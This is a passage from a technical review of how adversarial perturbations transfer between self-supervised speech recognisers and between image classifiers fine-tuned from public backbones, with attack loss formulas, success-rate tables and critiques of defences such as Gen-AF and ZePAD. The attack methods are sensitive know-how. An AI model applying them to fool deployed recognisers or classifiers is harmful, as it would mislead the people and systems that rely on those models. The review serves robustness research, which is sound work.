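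### Removing the pretraining

The models without self-supervised pretraining may have differed from the others in several ways, so the researchers also compared Wav2Vec2 networks with and without it. The networks without pretraining were trained directly on transcribed speech. Targeted attacks transferred much better when the models were pretrained. Differences in input or output type cannot explain this, because the architecture stayed the same.

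However, the networks without pretraining were poor recognisers, with a WER of 9.1% compared with a published figure of 3.0%. They may have failed to learn patterns that better-trained networks would have learned from the same transcripts. Some of the effect that the researchers attribute to pretraining could therefore come from the poor quality of these comparison models.

### One source model at a time

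Another experiment made attacks on a single source model and compared the results across pretext tasks. Its main table reports character-level success, which counts individual letters and spaces. For example, if the attacker wants "turn it off" and the model outputs "she is home", turning one into the other takes eight edits. The target has 11 characters, so the attack scores 27% without getting any word right. Unrelated sentences often score around 20%, so only results well above that are evidence of targeted transfer.

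Attacks made on HuBERT-Large scored 71.78% on Wav2Vec2-Large, and attacks in the other direction scored 49.27%, both well above chance. Word-level rates were much lower, at 39.18% and 17.47%, and were zero for most other pairs of models with different pretext tasks.

Noise made on one model usually failed to make a model with a different pretext task output any of the attacker's words. The high rates in the main experiment came from noise that already worked on two pretext tasks and that the researchers had checked against a third. Fooling Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT together probably forces the search towards patterns that many speech models use. The results are good evidence that such patterns exist, but they do not show that an ordinary attack on one model will find them.

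Shared features alone can't easily explain the difference between the two transfer directions, because any overlap between HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 is the same whichever model the attacker starts from. The difference could also arise because the two models have different margins, or because the search found more general patterns on HuBERT.

### The feature-overlap hypothesis

Olivier and colleagues propose that self-supervised models share more features because their pretext tasks require them to predict the input itself. A network trained only on transcripts can ignore any pattern in the sound that it does not need to identify the words. Many different sets of patterns may be sufficient, so two networks can learn different ones. Predicting hidden audio makes many more patterns useful, so a pretrained network should learn more of them and share more with other pretrained networks. The proposal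 builds on the non-robust feature account, in which attacks exploit fragile but predictive patterns.

A made-up example shows why overlap in what two networks learn would matter most for targeted attacks. Suppose speech contains 100 useful patterns, and each network trained on transcripts learns a random 30 of them. If an attack relies on one pattern in the source, there is a 30% chance that the target has learned it too. If each self-supervised network learns 80, the chance is 80%. But a targeted attack that makes the network output a whole sentence might need ten patterns at once. The chance that the target has all ten is about 10% for the self-supervised pair and less than one in 100,000 for the other pair. A moderate difference in overlap can therefore determine whether an attack that needs many patterns ever transfers, while an attack that needs only one transfers fairly often in both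 cases.

The researchers tested whether demanding targets really transfer worse. An ordinary targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier only has to put one chosen class first. They made the target more specific by also choosing which classes should come second, third and so on. Attacks with longer lists still worked on the network they were made for but transferred less and less to other networks. (The paper states the perturbation limit for this test in two different ways, so its exact rates are difficult to compare with other CIFAR-10 results.)

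The speech attack instead used an easier target, which was to add the word "But" to the start of the transcript. This attack transferred between recognisers without self-supervised pretraining about 18% of the time, although attacks that target full sentences hardly transfer between such models.

Both results support the claim that specific targets transfer worse. But neither test involved self-supervised models, so the only evidence for the other half of the hypothesis, that pretraining increases the overlap, is the transfer rates it was meant to explain. A simpler possible explanation for why specific targets transfer worse is that two models use the same patterns but weigh them slightly differently, which would be enough to change some of the attacker's words.

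### Do the models share more features?

Olivier and colleagues did not measure the overlap directly, and studies that compare the internal features of speech models give their hypothesis little support. *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2020), which covers an earlier generation of models, reports that models with the same objective always had more similar features than models with different objectives, and that the objective mattered more than the architecture.

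For the newer models, similarity seems to depend on the layer. *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (2024) found that the convolutional front ends of Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and Data2Vec produce features resembling a spectrogram, a plot of the energy at each frequency over time. Their final layers had little in common with almost any other representation compared. If the models share fragile patterns, the early layers are a plausible place to look for them.

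Sadok and Alameda-Pineda compared how certain measurements, such as sensitivity to added noise, change from layer to layer. The changes were very similar in HuBERT and WavLM, while Wav2Vec2 and Data2Vec differed from them in the deep layers. Yet attacks made on Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT worked far better on Data2Vec than on WavLM. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because these measurements can change in the same way in two models that contain different features.

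None of these comparisons is conclusive. Gupta and colleagues proved that networks with very different internal features can still share every attack on the input, and fine-tuning on transcripts also changes the features. A more direct test would measure gradient alignment between the fine-tuned recognisers, or repeat Ilyas and colleagues' retraining experiment with speech.

The models also share an architecture, much of their training audio and later training in transcription, and these could explain the transfer. Similar architecture and data do not guarantee transfer, though. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports attacks on networks that remove background noise from speech, using perturbations designed to be inaudible. The attacks did not transfer even between three versions of one network, Demucs, and attacks made on two versions together had a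 minor effect on the third. These networks output sound instead of text, so the result may not carry over to recognisers.

### Newer tests

The researchers later stated their conclusion more cautiously. In their 2022 abstract, they called self-supervised pretraining "the main cause" of the vulnerability and offered an explanation. In the abstract of a workshop version, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations Between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2023) called it "a major cause" and left out the explanation.

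Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of transfer between pretext tasks in *Hearing the Unspoken*. They trained a network to generate noise for live speech. The network takes the first one to four seconds of a recording and a language model's guess at the next words, and produces noise for a later three-second window. The attack was untargeted, and its noise was ten times as powerful relative to the speech as in the 2022 study (a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB instead of 30). Both recognisers were large models fine-tuned with CTC and had a clean WER of about 2%.

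Attacks transfer partially between Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, which were pre-trained on different pretext tasks. Averaged over 12 combinations of timing, attacks made on Wav2Vec2 raised HuBERT's word error rate to 11.3%, and attacks made on HuBERT raised Wav2Vec2's to 8.4%. After subtracting the clean errors, the transferred attacks added about 54% as much error on HuBERT as attacks made on HuBERT itself. The corresponding figure for Wav2Vec2 was about 33%.

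The stronger direction is the opposite of the one in the 2022 study:

| Source and target | Targeted success, characters (Olivier and colleagues) | Targeted success, words (Olivier and colleagues) | WER under untargeted attack (Xie and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT to Wav2Vec2 | 71.78% | 39.18% | 8.4% |
| Wav2Vec2 to HuBERT | 49.27% | 17.47% | 11.3% |

The direction of transfer in the 2022 study is somewhat uncertain. The captions of its transfer tables identify the rows as the source models, but the headers and text suggest that the columns are. The figures above follow the headers and text; the two studies would agree if the captions were correct.

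Xie and colleagues suggest that Wav2Vec2's contrastive task produces features whose weaknesses are more general, but they did not test this. Attacks from Wav2Vec2 to HuBERT were stronger on average, but attacks from HuBERT to Wav2Vec2 were stronger in four of the 12 timing combinations. Neither study is good evidence that one pretext task produces more transferable attacks than another.

A simpler attack, which added one fixed noise pattern made on Wav2Vec2 to every recording, also transferred fairly well. It raised HuBERT's WER to 8.5%, an increase about 70% as large as the one caused by the tailored noise. Much of the untargeted transfer therefore does not depend on the details of the sentence, and it is weaker evidence for extensive feature overlap than targeted transfer would be.

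Hardly any attacks transferred to Whisper-small. Those made on Wav2Vec2 raised its WER by an average of 0.33 percentage points from a baseline of about 4%. Olivier and Raj found that Whisper is easy to fool using its own gradients, so general robustness does not explain the failure. But Whisper differs from the other two models in more than its pretraining. It takes a spectrogram as input, and it writes its transcript one token at a time, so it can use the surrounding words to correct for a damaged stretch of sound. In the 2022 study, quieter noise disrupted every model without self-supervised pretraining. The generated noise covers only three seconds and relies on a guess about what comes next, so it is probably a weaker attack.

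Attacks in the other direction can work if they change the right features. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made untargeted attacks on Whisper-small and tried them on HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. Most attacks that added noise to the sound wave transferred poorly. Altering the features that a WavLM model computes from the recording, then converting the result back into sound, raised the WER to 39.8% on HuBERT and 42.1% on Wav2Vec2. The output is newly synthesised speech, so these figures are not comparable with results for faint added noise. But they suggest that recognisers with very different training depend on some of the same speech features, even when ordinary attacks fail to transfer between them.

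The strongest transfer in the recent work is from public speech models to copies that had undergone further fine-tuning. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) attacked the public models and tested the noise on the copies, whose average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Each copy started from the source model's weights, so this result does not measure transfer between pretext tasks.

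The three newer tests confirm that untargeted attacks transfer between Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. None included attacks designed to make a model output a chosen sentence, so they provide no independent check on the 2022 study's most distinctive result.

As with the image models, there is no baseline for how well attacks transfer between two speech models that differ only in random seed. Suitable models may already exist. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) pretrained two Wav2Vec2 models from different seeds, and did the same for each of two stages of HuBERT. The first stage predicts clusters of simple acoustic measurements, and the second predicts clusters of the first-stage network's internal features. The usual HuBERT model goes through both stages, so it differs from Wav2Vec2 in more than its use of classification instead of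 contrast. Fine-tuning all six models on the same transcripts and attacking each in turn would separate the effect of the pretext task from the effects of the seed and the second stage.

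## What fine-tuning keeps from the pretrained weights

Among speech recognisers, attacks transferred best from a public model to fine-tuned copies of it. Public image backbones carry the same risk. If a company builds a private classifier from a public backbone, an attacker can still download the backbone and attack that. The attack works on the classifier only if fine-tuning has left the weakness in place, so its success rate also measures how much of the pretrained network survives.

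### Attacking a backbone without its classifier

A backbone assigns no label, so an attacker has no wrong answer to aim for. Arakelyan and colleagues instead alter the image until its features point in a different direction from those of the clean image. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_B(x,\tilde x) = 1-\cos\left(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(\tilde x)\right)$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $\tilde x$ the altered one, and $f_\theta(x)$ the feature vector from a backbone with weights $\theta$. Suppose a backbone has only two features and gives a clean photo of a frog the vector (1, 0). If the altered photo gets (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. The attack raises this loss with PGD steps:

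$$\tilde x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_S\left(\tilde x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\tilde x_t}\mathcal{L}_B(x,\tilde x_t)\right)\right)$$

The attack is ordinary PGD except for the loss. It starts from a slightly randomised copy of the image because the loss is at its minimum at the clean image. The gradient there is zero, so PGD would never change the image.

Such an attack still works after linear probing because the backbone keeps its weights. The altered image shifts the features inside the finished classifier exactly as much as it did in the public backbone. The shift is harmless only if the new linear layer happens to give it little weight.

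Full fine-tuning changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta+\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is small, the shift in features becomes approximately

$$f_{\theta+\Delta}(\tilde x)-f_{\theta+\Delta}(x) \approx \left[f_\theta(\tilde x)-f_\theta(x)\right] + \left[J(\tilde x)-J(x)\right]\Delta$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the weights. The first bracket is the shift that the attacker produced on the public backbone, and the other term is the effect of fine-tuning on it. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only clean images, so it has no particular tendency to make the two cancel. The approximation gets worse as fine-tuning moves the weights further.

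### How much the attacker needs to know

Arakelyan and colleagues tested which details of the fine-tuning an attacker needs to know. They took 21 backbones, covering nine pretraining objectives, and fine-tuned each backbone on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Oxford Pets and Oxford Flowers. They added one or three classification layers and trained either those layers alone or the whole network. They then attacked each of the resulting 352 classifiers with adversarial examples made using the other classifiers that shared its backbone.

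Each backbone has 16 classifiers, one for each combination of four data sets, two kinds of fine-tuning and two depths, and these form 240 ordered pairs of source and target. The 21 backbones give about 5,000 pairs, so the study's total of roughly 20,000 comparisons probably includes several attacks per pair.

Transferred attacks fell furthest short of a white-box attack on the same target when the attacker did not know whether the target had been fully fine-tuned or only had new layers added to a frozen backbone. Not knowing the target's data set mattered less, and not knowing the depth of its classifier mattered least.

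When the target's backbone was frozen, attacks from other fine-tuned classifiers were nearly as strong as white-box attacks. When the target was fully fine-tuned, they were much weaker, and matching the target's data set or depth hardly helped. The attack on the backbone alone worked in both cases and beat almost all attacks from fine-tuned sources.

Adversarial examples transfer less well from a fine-tuned source than from the pretrained backbone, even though the fine-tuned source is closer in form to the finished classifier. This is because an attack on a fine-tuned source can exploit its own weaknesses as well as those it inherited. If two rounds of fine-tuning move the weights equally far in unrelated directions, the resulting classifiers are about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the backbone.

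In another test, the researchers used a ResNet-50 pretrained with SwAV, a method that groups views of images into clusters. They fine-tuned it into pairs of classifiers that differed only in batch size, then made adversarial examples on one classifier in each pair to try to fool the other. Examples made on the backbone alone worked as well or better on average. They describe this as comparing knowledge of the backbone's weights with knowledge of everything except the weights. But both classifiers in each pair started from the same SwAV weights, so an attacker would also need the backbone to train the matching classifier. The result supports the narrower conclusion that copying the target's fine-tuning recipe adds little for an attacker who already has the backbone.

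The study covers only pairs of models with a shared backbone. Its claim that its attacks beat a strong black-box method is also doubtful, because the baseline, Square Attack, was limited to 10 queries per image. The paper's literature review gives the usual budget as 1,000 to 100,000.

The success rates are not adjusted for the classifiers' errors on clean images, so they are hard to compare between backbones. For colourisation backbones, the average was 88% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 99% on CIFAR-100. For all the others, it was 48% to 63% on CIFAR-10 and 64% to 85% on CIFAR-100. A classifier that guesses at random is wrong 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100, so the colourisation classifiers may hardly have worked before the attack, rather than being especially vulnerable to it. The paper does not list their clean accuracies.

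### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that an attacker adds to every image. It is harder to find than a perturbation for one image, but it can be ready before anyone fine-tunes the backbone. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, designed one around a measurement of how far fine-tuning moves each layer. In two ResNets pretrained with SimCLRv2 and a vision transformer pretrained with MAE, the weights of the lowest layers changed least. They therefore attacked the first layer:

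$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 0.05}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert f^{1}_\theta(x+\delta)\rVert_F^2\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the shared pattern and $f^1_\theta$ is the output of the first layer. The squared norm is the sum of the squares of the output's values, so the attack makes the first layer respond as strongly as possible. A refined version also trains the pattern on random noise of varying brightness and contrast, so that it does not become too specific to the ImageNet photographs the attacker uses to develop it.

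The researchers fine-tuned each backbone on ten data sets and added the pattern to the test images. The table gives the average error rate in per cent.

| Backbone | Best earlier attack | Refined first-layer attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, SimCLRv2 | 59.3 | 72.2 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 69.3 | 77.8 |
| Vision transformer, MAE | 77.7 | 95.3 |

These are raw error rates, and the researchers report the best of four stages of the attack's training, which makes every method in the comparison look stronger. The limit of 0.05 is about 13/255, larger than the usual 8/255. Results also varied widely across the data sets being averaged. With the ResNet-101, the error was over 90% on five of the ten but 11.4% and 14.6% on two others.

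Comparing layers gives better evidence of what fine-tuning keeps. Attacking the middle layers worked best on ImageNet before fine-tuning, but attacking the lowest layers worked best on the ten fine-tuned tasks. The low layers are therefore not simply the weakest part of the network. Their advantage appears only after fine-tuning and a change of data, as one would expect if the attack depends on weights that fine-tuning preserves.

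Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, attacked backbones without assuming access to the pretraining images. Their method, AdvEncoder, trains a small network to generate a universal pattern. The training rewards moving the backbone's features away from their clean values and changing fine texture, on the theory that classifiers rely heavily on texture. They tested it with a perturbation limit of 10/255 on ResNet-18 backbones from 13 self-supervised pretraining methods and SupCon, a contrastive method that uses class labels.

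Average success rates for the different methods ranged from 61% to 88% for backbones pretrained on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 83% for those pretrained on ImageNet. The ranking depended on the pretraining images. SupCon was the most vulnerable method with CIFAR-10 pretraining and the least vulnerable with ImageNet pretraining. We may therefore learn little about the pretraining methods themselves by ranking them by vulnerability.

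The researchers also made perturbations on one backbone and tested them on classifiers built from others. They report that the perturbations transferred effectively across pretraining methods and across the two pretraining data sets when the final task was classifying traffic signs. The attack also remained effective after full fine-tuning of backbones pretrained with MoCo v2+, another contrastive method.

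They also tested Ban and Dong's attack, which did much worse than in the original paper. Its three versions succeeded 25% to 54% of the time on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, while AdvEncoder succeeded 53% to 62% of the time. The attacks were developed on CIFAR-10 images instead of ImageNet photographs, with a lower perturbation limit and smaller backbones. Any of these changes could have weakened an attack that depends on the details of the first layer.

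### Forcing a chosen answer

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, tried to control the finished classifier's output without knowing its classes. Their attacker picks any photograph as the "threat image" and alters other pictures until the backbone gives them nearly the same features as the threat image. The finished classifier should then assign the altered pictures the same label as the threat image.

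They train a network to produce a different perturbation for each picture $x$. The loss is

$$2\,\lVert f_\theta(\tilde x)-f_\theta(x_t)\rVert_2 + \lVert \tilde x-x\rVert_2$$

where $x_t$ is the threat image. Minimising it brings the features closer to those of the threat image while limiting the visible change. Using a single pattern for all pictures worked much less well, with average success rates of 9%, 35% and 76% on three data sets, compared with nearly 100% for individual perturbations.

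The cosine distance that Arakelyan and colleagues used was unreliable for making one image's features imitate another's. On CIFAR-10, the success rate for the MoCo v2+ backbone was 0% with cosine distance and 100% with ordinary distance. Cosine distance compares only the direction of two vectors, which is enough for pushing features away, but imitating another image also requires matching the length of its feature vector.

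The researchers then tested perturbations made on four backbones against classifiers built from other backbones. All the backbones were ResNet-18s pretrained on CIFAR-10, which was also the final task. The paper's averages include attacks on classifiers built from the same backbone used to make the perturbations, but the figures below exclude them.

| Attack made on | Average success on eight other backbones (%) | Lowest | Highest |
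|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 80.6 | 19.6 (VIbCReg) | 99.9 (SwAV) |
| SupCon | 76.2 | 54.5 (W-MSE) | 99.3 (NNCLR) |
| MoCo v2+ | 79.1 | 42.5 (W-MSE) | 99.4 (NNCLR) |
| SwAV | 56.4 | 3.6 (VIbCReg) | 93.3 (SimCLR) |

About a tenth of the test images already belong to the chosen class, so a success rate near 10% means the attack had no effect. Most of the results are far above that. Transfer is much stronger here than Pulfer and colleagues found between frozen image encoders, even under the stricter requirement that the attack produce a chosen answer.

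The result is hard to weigh because the description of the experiments gives no value for the perturbation limit. If the limit was large, the perturbations could have contained recognisable parts of the threat image, and any competent backbone would respond to those. The pretraining methods are also closely related. All of them compare different views of images, and none involves predicting rotations, solving jigsaws or filling in missing patches. Changing the pretraining method does not by itself prevent transfer, but these methods may be too similar for us to conclude much about pretext tasks in general.

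The attack also survived fine-tuning of the whole network on STL-10. For six backbones, the average success rate ranged from 84% to 100%. Lei and colleagues explain that the weights hardly changed, because pretraining had already brought them close to a good solution. STL-10 was an easy case because it shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on a less familiar task would probably change the weights more.

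### Architecture, pretraining and training data

When a source and target share a backbone, they usually share an architecture, a pretraining task, pretraining images and starting weights. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated some of these factors in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, a study of models that distinguish real pictures of people from manipulated or generated ones. They trained 60 detectors by combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of manipulated images.

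Two attacks altered 2,000 manipulated pictures, within a limit of 8/255, so that a source detector would accept them as authentic. The altered pictures were then tested on the 59 other detectors, and the success rates are net rates. One attack was a two-class version of AutoAttack. The other, CW-EOT, searches for a perturbation that still works on average after small random rotations, shifts, resizing and added noise. It also tries to push the source detector's output past the decision boundary by a set margin. Both attacks fooled the source detector more than 99% of the time on average, so poor transfer was not due to weak attacks.

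To measure the effect of one factor, the researchers compared pairs of detectors that matched on the others. For instance, they held the pretraining and the training images of source and target fixed and measured how much better attacks transferred when both detectors also had the same architecture. The table gives the increase in success rate in percentage points.

| What source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
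|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The exact architecture mattered most for AutoAttack, while pretraining and training images mattered more for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different kinds of similarity between networks, but they did not measure gradients or features to check. Their explanation fits an earlier result from Crawford and colleagues, who found that perturbations specific to one network usually stop working after random flips, crops and colour changes. CW-EOT rejects many such perturbations during its search, so those it keeps are more likely to be patterns that the networks learned from data.

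Shared starting weights cannot fully explain the pretraining result. In 750 of the 870 matched comparisons for pretraining, the source and target have different architectures, so they cannot have started from identical weights. Even if sharing the pretraining had raised success by the full 100 points in each of the other 120, it would still have had to add more than 8 points on average in the 750 to produce the overall effect of 21.3 points under CW-EOT. Similar pretraining therefore seems to leave similar weaknesses even in networks that never shared weights, and later training on deepfakes does not remove them.

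The figure for exact architecture is harder to interpret. In 40 of its 90 matched comparisons, the two detectors also had the same kind of pretraining. If each architecture was pretrained only once with each kind, the detectors in those 40 pairs started from the same weights, and part of the effect comes from the shared weights.

Face recognition pretraining uses people's identities as labels, and the standard ImageNet task uses class labels, so neither is a pretext task in the usual sense. The two differ in both their images and their tasks, so the study cannot show which difference matters. Each combination was trained only once, so the effect of the random seed is unknown.

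Average transfer was modest, at 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT, but different sources fooled the target on different pictures. When a picture counted as a success if any eligible source fooled the target with either attack, the average rose to 64.5%, even without sources that had the target's architecture or its complete training images. Sources with the same pretraining were still eligible, although shared pretraining was the most important factor for CW-EOT.

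### What fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning leaves many of a pretrained model's weaknesses in place, but it can remove all of the model's robustness. Chen and colleagues pretrained networks on the Selfie, Rotation and Jigsaw tasks, with and without adversarial training, and then fine-tuned them in several ways. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, in per cent.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
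|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Ordinary, pretrained blocks frozen | 6.30 | 18.22 | 2.68 |
| Adversarial | Ordinary, all weights | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary | Adversarial, all weights | 50.42 | 50.95 | 50.94 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, all weights | 51.05 | 50.40 | 49.61 |

After ordinary full fine-tuning, the adversarially pretrained networks had clean accuracy between 93% and 95%, but PGD fooled them on every test image. Freezing the pretrained blocks preserved a little robustness, but the ordinary layers above them still added many new weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

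This loss of robustness is consistent with the evidence that attacks survive fine-tuning. A classifier is robust on an image only if no allowed perturbation makes it misclassify that image, so one new fragile feature is enough to make it vulnerable. An attack made on the pretrained weights needs only one of their weaknesses to remain. Fine-tuning can therefore leave most of the network much as it was and still reduce robust accuracy to zero.

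Adversarial pretraining added almost nothing to robust accuracy when the fine-tuning was also adversarial. Average robust accuracy over the three tasks was 50.4% with adversarial pretraining, 50.8% with ordinary pretraining and 47.2% with no pretraining. Chen and colleagues say that robust pretraining mainly speeds up adversarial fine-tuning, which took 46 to 50 epochs instead of 99. But after ordinary pretraining it took 45 epochs for Rotation, 46 for Jigsaw and 60 for Selfie, so ordinary pretraining gave most of the same speedup.

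Full fine-tuning also changes which pretrained models are the most vulnerable. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* compares a supervised ResNet-50 with ResNet-50s from seven self-supervised methods. With linear probes on other datasets, the supervised model lost 60% of its accuracy under attack, and the self-supervised models lost between 51% and 60%. Full fine-tuning narrowed the gap considerably.

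Full fine-tuning reduced vulnerability to perturbations made separately for each image more than vulnerability to universal perturbations. For per-image perturbations, the average loss of accuracy fell from 60% with linear probes to 49% after full fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, a model's vulnerability on ImageNet barely predicted its vulnerability on the new task, with a rank correlation of 0.12. For universal perturbations, the average loss fell from 49% to 43%, and the correlation stayed at 0.88.

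With only eight models, the figure of 0.12 is imprecise, but the contrast between the two correlations is large. This contrast agrees with Ban and Dong's finding that a universal attack can exploit layers that fine-tuning barely changes. The evidence is indirect, however, because these attacks used each finished model's own gradients and did not need to transfer between models.

In one test on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning swapped the most and least robust models. Under a single-step attack on linear probes, the SwAV model lost the largest share of its accuracy, 79%, and the supervised model lost the smallest, 53%. After full fine-tuning, SwAV lost the smallest share, 17%, and the supervised model lost the largest, 35%. A single-step attack can miss perturbations that PGD would find, so these percentages probably overstate how robust the fine-tuned models are.

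### Defences applied during fine-tuning

Someone who fine-tunes a public backbone controls the fine-tuning but not the pretraining. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) began by testing existing defences against AdvEncoder and Ban and Dong's attack, using traffic-sign classifiers built on ImageNet backbones.

None of the defences worked well. The researchers processed the images in 19 ways, including blurring, compression and added noise. At the strongest settings, AdvEncoder still succeeded more than 40% of the time, and some of these methods ruined accuracy on clean images. Removing 60% of the backbone's weights cut clean accuracy by nearly 30% but reduced the attacks' success only slightly. When the researchers trained a new network to imitate the backbone, the attacks still succeeded more than 50% of the time on average.

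Adversarial training of the linear classifier alone also left average attack success above 50%. This is expected with a frozen backbone, because the altered image still produces the same shift in features. Adversarial training of the whole network helped somewhat but noticeably reduced clean accuracy.

Gen-AF has two stages. The first adversarially trains the whole network, with a very small learning rate for the backbone and a normal one for the classifier. An extra loss term keeps clean images in roughly the same positions relative to one another in feature space. The second stage estimates how much each layer contributes to robustness, freezes the important layers and trains the rest on clean images to recover accuracy.

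Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, cite an example in which Gen-AF raised accuracy on attacked images from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 81.99% to 68.69%. They were presenting a rival method, so they had reason to choose an example with a large drop in clean accuracy.

ZePAD, an alternative defense, uses three backbones instead of one. The defender adversarially fine-tunes two public backbones from different self-supervised methods and trains a third, new network only on clean local images. Each backbone has its own classifier, and the system relies on how confident each classifier is. The clean network should be more confident on ordinary images, and the adversarially fine-tuned ones on attacked images. The defender needs only one round of adversarial fine-tuning and can then use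 the same backbones for several tasks.

The abstract reports a 29.20% improvement in clean performance and a 73.86% gain in robustness "in certain cases", though the paper's list of contributions puts the robustness gain at 73.05%. For backbones pretrained on CIFAR-10, ZePAD raised average clean accuracy on pictures of house numbers from 66.4% to 94.6%, but barely changed it on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. With the SupCon backbone, it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.83 points. The large gains probably come mostly from the extra network, since a model trained on house numbers should classify them better than a backbone pretrained on animals and vehicles.

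ZePAD also assumes that backbones from different self-supervised methods share few weaknesses. Lei and colleagues' targeted attack gives reason to doubt this, because perturbations made on SimCLR forced the attacker's chosen answer on other backbones about 81% of the time. ZePAD's adversarial fine-tuning may remove many of these shared weaknesses. But its threat model covers only attackers who work from public backbones, and someone with access to all three finished networks could look for a perturbation that makes the most confident one wrong.

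## Adversarial training and ensembles of pretext tasks

Combining several networks, as ZePAD does, protects a classifier only if one perturbation rarely fools them all. Chen and colleagues tried an earlier version of this idea with an ensemble that averaged the outputs of Selfie, Rotation and Jigsaw classifiers. They hoped that when one classifier failed, the others would still be correct. But they trained all three adversarially, and several studies suggest that this makes networks more alike.

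### Why adversarial training may increase shared weaknesses

Adversarial training penalises reliance on patterns that an attacker can reverse within the perturbation limit, so a network has fewer patterns to use. Suppose 100 patterns predict the label. Two ordinary networks that each rely on a random 30 would share about nine. If adversarial training leaves only 40 usable patterns, two networks that each rely on 30 must share at least 20.

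The patterns a network still uses after adversarial training are robust ones, which ordinary networks can use too. Attacks should therefore transfer better from adversarially trained networks to ordinary ones than the other way round, as they did between FARE and CLIP.

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, provided early evidence that robust networks are more alike. A common measure of similarity is linear CKA, which compares the activations of two networks on the same images. If the matrices $A$ and $B$ hold the activations, with one row per image and each column centred on zero, then

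$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert B^\top A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^\top B\rVert_F}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. It can be misleadingly high, as Jones explains in the blog post *a better index of similarity*. If one network detects cats' ears and another detects cats' tails, their activations rise and fall together, because most photographs of cats show both.

To separate such features, the researchers altered a photograph of a different subject, such as a toucan, until one network's activations matched those for a cat. Matching a tail detector's activations produces a toucan with a cat's tail, and an ear detector does not respond to it. Across nine ImageNet architectures, average similarity was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on these "inverted" images, but it rose as the networks became more robust. The overlap between robust and ordinary networks was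 also asymmetric.

Inverted images resemble targeted adversarial examples with no limit on the size of the change. If a second network also responds to the altered toucan image as it would to a cat, the attack has in effect transferred. These results are therefore more direct evidence about transfer than most comparisons of internal features.

In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) found something similar on CIFAR-10. They trained two ResNets and two VGG networks with two seeds each. After adversarial training, even networks with different architectures had a lot in common by this kind of measure. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks had less in common.

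A later replication, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025), found more mixed results using four similarity measures and three data sets. With ordinary photographs, similarity rose with robustness on ImageNet, but three of the four measures showed no significant trend on CIFAR-10 or on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With inverted images, similarity also rose with robustness on all three data sets.

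Robust networks also agreed less often about the class of an unaltered image. The disagreement seems to come mostly from the final layer. When the researchers trained new linear classifiers on the frozen features of their most robust ImageNet networks, the new classifiers agreed more often than the originals. Two robust networks can therefore disagree about an unaltered image and still respond similarly to an altered one, so disagreement on unaltered images is not a reliable sign that an ensemble will resist attack.

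### Attacks made on adversarially trained networks

None of these studies measured ordinary adversarial transfer. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) measured it in *Defense That Attacks*. They adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet and collected a normally trained version of each. Their transfer test used both versions of four small architectures as sources and both versions of eight large ones as targets, which gives 32 source-target pairs for each combination of training types.

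The MIG attack combines the source model's gradients over 20 versions of an image, from nearly black to full brightness, and carries momentum from one step to the next. Its adversarial examples transfer between convolutional networks and transformers better than those from PGD. The researchers applied MIG to 2,000 images with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

Awad and colleagues report only the accuracy that remained under attack. The table adds each group's average clean accuracy, taken from their full results, and the share of it lost under attack. All figures are percentages.

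| Source | Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3 | 32.9 | 58 |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 64.3 | 48.1 | 25 |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 78.3 | 26.6 | 66 |
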